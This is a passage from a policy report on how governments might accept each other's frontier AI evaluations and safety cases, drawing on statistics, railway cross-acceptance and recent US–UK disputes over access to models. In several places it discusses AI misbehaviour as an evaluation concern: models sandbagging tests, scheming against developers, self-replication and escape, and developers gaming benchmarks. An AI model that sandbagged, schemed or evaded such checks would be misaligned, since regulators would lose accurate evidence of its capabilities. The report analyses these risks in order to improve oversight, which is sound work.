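For the first three options, governments also have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, a limit statisticians call the equivalence margin. Two results are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the margin. The table uses a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction.

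| Difference between two institutes' scores | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | -2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 1 point | -9 to 11 | Uncertain, more data needed |
| 3 points | 2 to 4 | Equivalent, despite a real difference |
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | Not equivalent |

The second row is the most likely to mislead a government. The institutes have found no significant difference, but only because their data are too imprecise to reveal one. For example, Singapore's and South Korea's scores for one model on Singapore's six office tasks were less than two points apart. With 60 runs each, however, the interval for the difference is about -11 to 15 points. If the gap stayed the same, each institute would need about 940 runs to show equivalence within 5 points, even if every run were independent.

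The novice trial has the same limitation. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two governments agreed to ignore any effect smaller than a factor of 1.5, the interval would have to lie between 0.67 and 1.5 to rule out a larger one, but it is far wider than that. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

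A larger trial could settle the question, but it would be expensive. If about 6% of people succeeded with or without AI, researchers would need nearly 600 people in each group for a 90% chance of showing that the rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. That margin might be too wide, because it would include an increase from 6% to almost 11% with AI.

The EU's "negligible margin of error" could give developers an incentive to use less precise tests. If a developer reads it as the error of its own benchmark, a less precise benchmark makes it easier to conclude that a new model is no more capable than the old one. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors but doesn't specify its size. In an equivalence test with a fixed margin, a less precise benchmark makes it harder to reach the same conclusion.

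A government that accepts foreign evaluations and worries mainly about missed dangers could limit how far a foreign institute may understate a model's abilities, and set no limit on overstatement.

### Agreement on 20 models

Institutes that compare only classifications need a different calculation. Suppose two institutes test 20 models and agree every time about which side of a threshold each one falls on. If their true disagreement rate is p, the chance of 20 agreements in a row is (1 - p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

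p = 1 - 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The institutes could therefore still disagree about up to 14% of models. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to agree on 59 models in a row, more than three times as many as CSIS counted above the EU's threshold. A single disagreement among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22%.

The choice of models matters as much as the number. If both institutes called 90% of models safe at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The most serious mistake is for the foreign institute to clear a model that the accepting country would consider dangerous, and the institutes can measure how often that happens only by testing dangerous models. If 5 of the 20 models were dangerous and the foreign institute identified all of them, its true miss rate for dangerous models could still be as high as 45%.

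These figures also apply to future models only if those models resemble the ones tested. Two institutes that agree about chatbots might disagree about agents that work for days without supervision. The institutes would need to repeat the comparison as models changed, and include some models near the threshold each time.

### Could governments share a threshold?

A shared threshold looks most achievable for narrow risks. The American laws, the EU's Code and the largest developers all cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A specific question, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a known biological agent, should have the same answer in Paris as in Tokyo. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter think it could be a starting point for global standards, though they are judging their own work.

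Governments may accept different amounts of risk even when they agree about a model's abilities. The EU's Code invokes the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Another government might give more weight to the benefits, for example because its drug companies use the same biological knowledge to develop vaccines. Some countries are also more vulnerable than others. A model that can break into older hospital computers is more dangerous to a country that still uses them.

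Equivalence is still possible despite these differences. Two governments could set different limits on the same scale, as they do with pesticides. One might refuse any model that makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, while another allows a factor of two. Each would have to publish its limit, but American and European law currently leaves the choice of limit largely to developers.

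A common scale for autonomy is further off. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI placed autonomous replication in its research category, for risks that are poorly understood or that evaluators can't yet measure well enough. Governments could agree that they don't want a model to copy itself and escape control, but they would still lack a reliable way to compare how well two sets of safeguards prevent it.

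## Could one country accept a safety case approved in another?

A country could probably accept some parts of a foreign safety case, mainly those about the model itself. It would still have to check claims about the service built around the model and about local use. Governments don't yet approve safety cases for frontier models, so the best evidence comes from published templates, one case that Google DeepMind published, and older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The railway industry has the most relevant experience, because it has tried to reuse safety cases across borders.

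### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk. The example below simplifies the template and uses made-up numbers.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a small model through its website and argues that the model can't meaningfully help a novice break into a power company's computers. The template defines "meaningfully" by dividing attackers into tiers. The model must not raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

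| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model in this way creates no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Stated context | People can use the model only through the developer's website, and the case expires after six months |
| Sub-claims | Novices with the model do worse than apprentices without it; the test puzzles are a fair substitute for real attacks; the evaluators brought out the model's full ability |
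| Evidence | Novices solve 10% of hacking puzzles with a search engine and 18% with the model, while apprentices solve 35% with a search engine |
| Doubts | The developer may have picked puzzles that the model is bad at; the model may have underperformed on purpose; attackers may use methods that governments keep secret |

The developer connects the parts with two kinds of reasoning. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each type of attack, and it replaces claims it can't test with ones it can. For example, it can't let novices attack a real power company, so it gives them puzzles instead. Each step needs its own justification, because the list of attacks might be incomplete or the puzzles too artificial. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim.

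The template concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with them is unlikely to be very dangerous elsewhere. That is debatable, because a model might help experts more than novices. A complete case would need separate evidence about skilled attackers.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later work could assign probabilities. Suppose the top claim depends on five sub-claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a second reviewer gives each sub-claim 90%, the figure falls to 59%. Small disagreements about each sub-claim can therefore add up to a large disagreement about the whole case, although a false sub-claim wouldn't necessarily lead to an attack.

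### Why equivalence seems to fit

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. It counts flexibility as an advantage because developers can use whichever methods suit their system. Feakins and colleagues likewise link safety cases to regulation that sets goals and lets companies decide how to meet them.

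Under outcome equivalence, a country could accept two different safety cases as meeting the same objective, just as a food authority could accept sausages treated with either strong heat or high pressure. One developer might show that its model can't help a novice attacker. Another, with a more capable model, might show that its account checks and monitoring stop novices from misusing it.

Flexibility also makes cases harder to compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. It proposes common categories for claims, arguments and evidence, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare cases that a government body or accredited assessor had checked. Governments could extend such a registry across borders.

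Countries would need only a little harmonisation to share terms, but much more to share arguments. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because doing so would remove the flexibility that justifies using safety cases. An agreement between countries would face the same trade-off between harmonisation and flexibility if it prescribed how developers must argue.

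### What resists transfer

A safety case applies only to the deployment it describes. Goemans and colleagues want developers to specify whether they will release a model in stages or worldwide at once, and whether people can download it. In their template, the developer monitors for unforeseen types of attack, revises the case in response and, if necessary, takes the model offline. That plan fails for an open-weight model once people have copies.

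A safety case approved in one country could fail in another even if the model and the website stayed the same. Suppose the developer guards against attacks by reading suspicious conversations and warning the national cyber authority. If the second country's privacy law forbids reading those conversations, or its authority has no staff to act on the warnings, the safeguard is much weaker there. Filters that the developer tested only in English may also miss harmful requests in the local language.

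Some evidence will be confidential, so foreign reviewers may see only a summary. Even reviewers who see the same evidence may reach different conclusions. Suppose two reviewers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and the model then fails every test for it. Both think a model without the skill would fail every test 95% of the time. The first reviewer trusts the tests and thinks a model with the skill would fail them all only 10% of the time. The second worries about weak elicitation and puts that figure at 50%.

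First reviewer: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

Second reviewer: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

The two reviewers give different estimates of the chance that the model lacks the skill because they disagree about how good the tests are. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and the test results they share can't resolve their disagreement.

Differences in legal tradition also make acceptance harder. British safety regulation expects companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. A British reviewer might therefore ask whether the developer could reasonably have done more, while a reviewer in a country with a fixed risk limit might ask only whether the model meets it.

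### How railways divide the work

Railway signalling equipment has to work with local tracks, trains and operating rules, but assessing every component again in each country would waste effort. European railways therefore use "cross-acceptance", which the European standards body CENELEC defines as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment.

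CENELEC's *SIST-TP CLC/TR 50506-1* (2007), a guide to the process, distinguishes three things that can each have a safety case:

- a generic product, such as a device that counts axles to detect whether a train has left a section of track
- a generic application, such as a standard control system for level crossings
- a specific application, meaning one installation, such as the crossing on a particular road

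Suppose a railway wants to use a foreign level-crossing system. Under the guide, it defines its own requirements and meets the supplier, the approval authority, the operators and the assessor to identify hazards. The railway and the supplier then examine what differs from the original use, such as colder winters or faster trains. An assessor who knows the local operating conditions reviews those differences, and the supplier may also run a field trial. Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, lets a project refer to existing generic safety cases to avoid repeating assessments.

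Each country still approves specific applications itself. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the main European standard for signalling electronics, limits cross-acceptance to generic products and applications and excludes "any single specific application".

EU law helps countries trust each other's railway safety assessors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* requires an independent assessor to examine significant changes to a railway, covering both the design process and the result. If the risk assessment is not meant for mutual recognition, the national safety authority can agree to relax some requirements for the assessor, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality. The regulation also defines some terms numerically, which gives assessors a shared vocabulary that AI reviewers lack. A "highly improbable" failure, for example, happens no more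 than once per billion operating hours.

### How well has cross-acceptance worked?

Cross-acceptance has progressed slowly. Rail Engineer's *Cross acceptance of systems and equipment* reports that a committee of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers proposed it in 1992. In a later lecture to the institution, Professor Rod Muttram explained how hard it can be to get everyone involved to support it.

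According to IRG-Rail, a group of European rail regulators, freight wagons and many coaches have been technically able to travel throughout Europe for decades. Locomotives and self-propelled trains still face many restrictions because signalling and electrification differ between national networks. A report by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) covers separate checks that equipment on a train is compatible with equipment beside the track.

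Shared technology doesn't remove local differences. Australia is adopting the European train control system, and NTC's *Interoperability Requirements Assessment* has a section on discrepancies between the versions along the country's east coast.

These difficulties don't show that dividing the safety case was a mistake, since even a good safety case can't make a locomotive run on the wrong voltage. CENELEC has kept the approach. Estonia's standards catalogue lists the guide, *CLC/TR 50506-1*, as withdrawn since November 2018, but Sweden's catalogue lists EN 50129 as its replacement. The 2024 draft of that standard still includes generic and specific safety cases and adds guidance on reusing existing systems. It is harder to tell how many repeat assessments the approach has saved.

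### Which claims about a model could cross a border?

The railway division can be adapted to a frontier model.

| Railway equivalent | Claims about a frontier model | What a second country could do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | What the model can do without safeguards when evaluators try hard to bring out its abilities | Accept the claims if it trusts the tests and the evaluators |
| Generic application | How well the service's filters, monitoring and account checks prevent misuse | Accept claims about parts that work the same way locally, and test the rest |
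| Specific application | How safe the service is for one country, given its laws, languages, users and vulnerable systems | Make its own assessment |

In the novice attacker example, the 18% score is a claim about the model. A promise to close suspicious accounts within an hour is a claim about the service. A claim that local power companies can withstand a novice's attack is about the country where the model is used.

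The division works only if each claim states the conditions under which it holds. If evaluators allowed the model 5 million tokens per puzzle, their result may not apply to attackers who can use 50 million. The EN 50129 draft has sections on managing such "safety-related application conditions" and on how one safety case depends on another. AI safety cases would need both, because software tools added by the service can give a model abilities it lacked in the original test.

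Feakins and colleagues would probably be wary of such a division. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at different stages of development affect one another. They think a safety case should cover how the developer designed and trained the model, not just tests of the finished model. A second country couldn't repeat that part of the assessment, so it would have to rely on foreign officials who had examined the developer's work, as drug regulators rely on each other's factory inspections.

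In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse a developer's safety case inside another organisation's. They started with the case Google DeepMind published in 2025 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

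The researchers invented a company that makes robots that share workplaces with people, and played its safety experts and decision-maker. The company first wanted to use the model throughout the business. The team couldn't resolve serious doubts about DeepMind's safety case, so it limited the plan to a coding agent for product developers and added its own controls. By the end of the 12-week project, the team was deciding whether to pay for more controls and evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

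The trial doesn't show that reuse is impossible, because DeepMind hadn't written its case for outside companies to build on. But Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently provide cases designed for reuse, so a government would have the same problem as the imaginary company.

Updates are another difficulty. A company that builds a service on someone else's model may not control when the model changes, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out. The EU's railway regulation has a test for which changes need a new review. When a change affects safety, the company making it considers its novelty, its complexity, the worst credible failure, and whether the company can monitor and reverse the change. It must also consider recent changes it judged insignificant, so that a series of small changes doesn't escape review.

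As models improve, countries may be able to accept less of a safety case approved elsewhere. A developer can't use the novice argument for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says has reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. The case for releasing such a model has to rest mainly on safeguards, and arguments about safeguards depend more on the service and the country than arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

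### Can a good argument hide weak evidence?

Critics worry that a safety case can be persuasive but poorly supported. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision. They also cite the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. This is a serious problem for recognition because a foreign official may see little except the document.

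An outside review of DeepMind's case shows that the worry is reasonable. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team that also included Barrett and Bloomfield praised the case for its clear structure and for listing some of its own weaknesses. DeepMind had argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic awareness of its situation and stealth that matches the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

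The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak support to the broader claims about real use. They considered doing a calculation like the one above for two reviewers, but published no numbers because the estimates would have been too subjective.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required deception. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm.

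Some of the gaps would have been obvious to a foreign regulator. The case didn't define severe harm or specify whether "model" included the software tools and safeguards around it. It covered "internal deployment" but didn't specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. However, the reviewers didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision, and if it was only a research exercise, they held it to an unusually high standard.

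Independent review can therefore expose weak evidence with moderate effort. Six people worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. That is about 1% of the time EASA spent on the 737 MAX, although the team reviewed a single published case and had little contact with DeepMind.

Recording doubts about a safety case helps only if someone follows them up. DeepMind listed possible defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. A second country could ask the first how it answered each doubt, then examine the doubts that matter most to its own decision.

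The accepting country may also need to know whether the foreign officials understood what they approved. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents written by AI can look coherent even when nobody understands the argument. They propose that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether their decision depends on it. They also suggest testing whether decision-makers find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. The researchers designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

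## Will governments share the access and findings that recognition needs?

Governments share evaluation methods fairly readily, but they don't reliably share access to unreleased models or findings about weapons and cyberattacks. In food trade, an importing country can send auditors to foreign meat factories and refuse the meat if the exporter keeps them out. An AI institute usually needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, and in September 2026 the US government asked developers not to give British testers that permission.

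### How Britain lost early access

By 9 September 2026, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British observers feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

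A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

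In October, the White House reportedly reversed its position and allowed developers to give AISI early access again. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, attributes this to a Telegraph report of 11 October and says that President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and also covered Google DeepMind's models.

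*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption lasted at least 32 days for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already withheld that model by 9 September.

The immediate harm to Britain may have been small, since Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. But the US government had cut off another government's evidence without any change to the law in either country. Any third country that relied on AISI's results would have lost them too.

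There is a reasonable case for a short American head start. A model that finds security flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them, so it is safer for few people to have it until the flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so the same reasoning supports early access for Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate to give AISI a right to test models. Even a new law might not secure access, because a developer that received conflicting instructions from London and Washington could stop offering the model in Britain.

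Britain lost access to two Anthropic models under the American export controls of June 2026, and asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies. A US official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). Agencies in the department that froze Anthropic's Fable model had tested it and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

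Access returned after weeks of negotiations. By August the administration also wanted to approve the lists of partners that get early access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official said the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

### Rules that foreign officials can't read

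Food authorities publish the rules they want others to judge. A country that wants to export meat to the United States can read the American regulations and find out what FSIS will review.

By contrast, the White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that others in the industry worried that companies outside that group wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

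A foreign government has the same problem. An EU official can't judge whether the American review protects as well as the EU's rules without knowing which tests it includes and what result would delay a release. The United States could show the framework to a few allies in confidence, which might be enough for an agreement with one of them, but outside experts couldn't check that ally's judgment.

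American findings may also become harder to obtain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that CAISI would probably keep evaluating models but might not be able to publish its findings. CAISI's detailed report on DeepSeek V4 Pro offers only limited reassurance, because it came out before June and covered a Chinese model that anyone could download, not an unreleased American one.

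### Why some tests and findings stay secret

A test question loses value once a model has seen the answer. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking puzzles. If 30 leak into its training data and it memorises them, it will solve those 30 and about 40% of the other 70, scoring 58 without having become any better at hacking. A dishonest developer could also use leaked puzzles to lower the score, by training the model to fail them. Food tests don't have this weakness, because bacteria grow the same way whether or not the laboratory's method is public.

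Sharing the questions with more institutes makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. If a model correctly solves a weapons design problem, the transcript contains part of the design. Governments therefore have good reason to classify such transcripts, and a Semafor commentary assumes they would want to keep offensive cyber capabilities private.

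The clearest example is the discovery of possible weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

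The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions.

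Evaluators would struggle to share proof of such a capability safely. They could convince a foreign government by showing it the mathematics, but anyone who obtained the mathematics could try to use it without the model. VandeHei reports a fear among American intelligence officials that China could steal the work. The NSA did publish a warning and guidelines for companies. Other governments can follow that advice, but they can't check for themselves how urgent it is.

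Foreign governments may not even learn that a review took place. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what works like "a secret regulatory regime". If other countries knew why, they could look for the same danger in models built elsewhere.

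Secrecy makes the more cautious kinds of recognition harder, because raw test data are often too sensitive to share. A one-line conclusion is much safer to share, but the government that receives it has to trust the sender almost completely. Chemical regulators face this choice less often, because studies of how pesticides affect rats rarely contain information that would help someone make a weapon.

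### Who has something to offer?

Both parties to a food agreement usually want to export. When the EU and the United States reopened their shellfish trade, producers on each side gained a market, so each government had a reason to let the other's auditors in.

Frontier models come mainly from the United States and China. Most other countries have no comparable model to evaluate, so they have no approval of their own to offer in exchange. Even China had limited leverage in mid-2026. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites a January estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that China was about six months behind. It also quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider its restrictions.

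A country can rely on published American results without offering anything in return. But it needs bargaining power to get the transcripts, send observers or secure a promise that the United States will warn it when a conclusion changes. Threatening to ban the model may not help much. If a country provides 1% of a developer's revenue, a ban costs the developer that 1%, while the country's own companies lose one of the best models available.

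Some governments have more to offer than others. The EU has a large market and can restrict models that break its rules, while Britain has expertise in testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its testing software, Inspect. They think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. However, Britain's expertise did not prevent the interruption in September.

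Restrictions could eventually weaken the American position. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) points to growing frustration with the United States and growing interest elsewhere in independent AI. Leicht expects Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, to be an attractive back-up for some uses.

Bargaining power matters less for open-weight models, because any institute with enough computing power can test them without asking the US or Chinese government. Institutes could therefore practise accepting each other's results on these models first. But their evaluations come too late to prevent a release unless the developer gives them early access.

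### Who runs the joint tests?

Even the institutes that cooperate most closely have unequal capacity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in its three published joint exercises. For each member in each exercise, the paper recorded who designed the tests and who controlled the resources needed to run them. This produced 29 records, because the United States missed the third exercise.

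In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other members, Australia ran models in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran them in the test of agents. Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the multilingual exercise, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the later test of agents, they also created tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and the lead institutes' tools scored them. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the agent test's design without leading it, only Kenya's did not run models.

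This division of work can leave errors uncorrected. The AI judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the staff to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the judges. The network has no Indian member. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

National wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the models, since Canada is rich and didn't run them. It translated prompts and analysed the Cantonese and Farsi results, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to do something else. Seven of the 29 records contain little information, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it.

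Recognition depends heavily on whether an institute could repeat a foreign test it doubted. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own dedicated computing power. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. South Korea and Singapore came closer to this in their own exercise, where each institute built a test system and ran the models itself.

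An accepting country doesn't need to match the tester's resources. Food importers don't duplicate foreign factories, but they do send inspectors who can recognise a badly run one. An institute whose staff have never run an evaluation may find it hard to tell whether foreign evaluators tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability.

### What governments already share

Despite these obstacles, several governments have agreed to exchange information. Under the partnership they renewed on 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the Cabinet Office announcement, the two governments commit only to exploring staff exchanges, which would let each institute watch the other at work.

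The Five Eyes already cooperate on AI and cyber risk. In June, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint statement by the heads of their cyber security agencies, warned that frontier models would transform cyberattacks within months. A secure channel within the alliance could carry findings too dangerous to publish. But six of the ten members of the institutes' network, including France, Japan and Kenya, are outside the alliance and would need another route.

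Such partnerships are easy to interrupt. In 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum in which their institutes agreed to develop a shared approach to evaluations and to test at least one publicly accessible model together. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that it might also lead to staff exchanges. The memorandum didn't stop the White House from asking developers to withhold models two years later. In December 2025 the United States suspended a broader technology deal that the two countries had announced that September, according to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*.

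Australia and Norway have also made agreements with Britain, and the Paris Declaration commits more countries to publishing non-sensitive findings. None of these arrangements gives one government a right to inspect another's testers, whereas countries that import food can inspect foreign factories.

The United States and China would need a different approach, because neither is likely to rely on the other's word. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could check that each is keeping shared safety commitments. The paper first turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then considers three ways to check them, which broadly rely on human inspectors (oversight), mathematical evidence (proof) and checks built into computing equipment (infrastructure).

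Verification requires less trust than recognition and could make recognition easier. For example, evaluators could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters. A foreign official with access to the released model could recompute the code to confirm that the evaluators had tested the same version. A match would not show that they had tested it well, and the official couldn't compute the code for a model available only through a website.

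Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing. Politics is also an obstacle. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. American officials who believe this will be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors more access to frontier models, even for safety checks.

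## What would a workable agreement contain, and what would it risk?

A workable agreement would probably let countries use each other's test results for a few named risks, while each country still made its own decision about every model. The main drawback is the loss of a second check. Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to rely on each other's AI oversight, but the proposals are mostly broad, so many of the details have to come from trade practice.

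### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. National regulators would license developers and oversee their models. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them.

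The check would probably cover results as well as laws. Trager and colleagues compare it to the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering and assesses countries against 11 outcomes. Governments could choose how to regulate, so the proposal resembles equivalence for a whole food control system. But all members would share one minimum standard, whereas food-importing countries each set their own level of protection.

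Certified countries could ban products containing AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a country that broke the agreement, whereas they normally need it to impose a punishment. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version would be harder to launch and that it might unravel if a key country left.

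Belfield (2024) proposes a similar plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under this plan, only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips.

Both plans assumed that national regulation would develop further than it has. Trager and colleagues thought countries would probably adopt licensing, or something close to it, in the following years. The United States and the United Kingdom still rely mainly on voluntary testing, so a certifier would have little regulation to assess there. Certification also can't guarantee that a country will enforce its rules later, as American officials discovered after they approved Brazil's meat inspectors.

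### Smaller proposals

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers how the EU's AI Office and the UK's AISI could work together. In a table row on interpreting evaluations, it suggests that the two "mutually recognise evaluation results", but gives no further detail. The same row suggests that both institutions interpret the results separately when the methods are uncertain. Together, these suggestions make a sensible rule that one institution can rely on the other's interpretation of a well-understood test, but both should interpret the results of a new or doubtful one.

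The rule would be hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr and colleagues want the institutions to work separately on evaluations that involve sensitive information or extensive access to a model, as many tests for weapons-related skills do. But they also think AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office, and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Recognition would also have been one-sided at first, because when they wrote in March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none.

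The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes mutual recognition of safety rules and technical standards, coordinated through the United Nations. A year later, Qiao and colleagues extended the idea to evaluation results, as a step to follow joint testing. Few countries seem ready for either form of recognition. Of the 24 countries Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certification, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

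*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI institutes would oversee audits and could pause a model's development. It also quotes AISI's warning that evaluations can't yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. That is a strong objection to accepting another country's safety decisions, but a weaker one to accepting its measurements, since a score can be useful without proving that a model is safe.

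Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If so, a government could rely more confidently on a foreign institute's low scores than on its high ones, as long as the institute tried thoroughly to elicit the capability.

### Eight clauses

The table sets out a possible agreement and separates what researchers have proposed from what trade practice suggests.

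| Clause | What it would do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover named risks, with a separate annex for each | Trager and colleagues want early agreement on types of risk; the annexes come from trade |
| What countries accept | Cover test data and answers to agreed questions, but not release decisions | Trade practice, mainly in chemicals |
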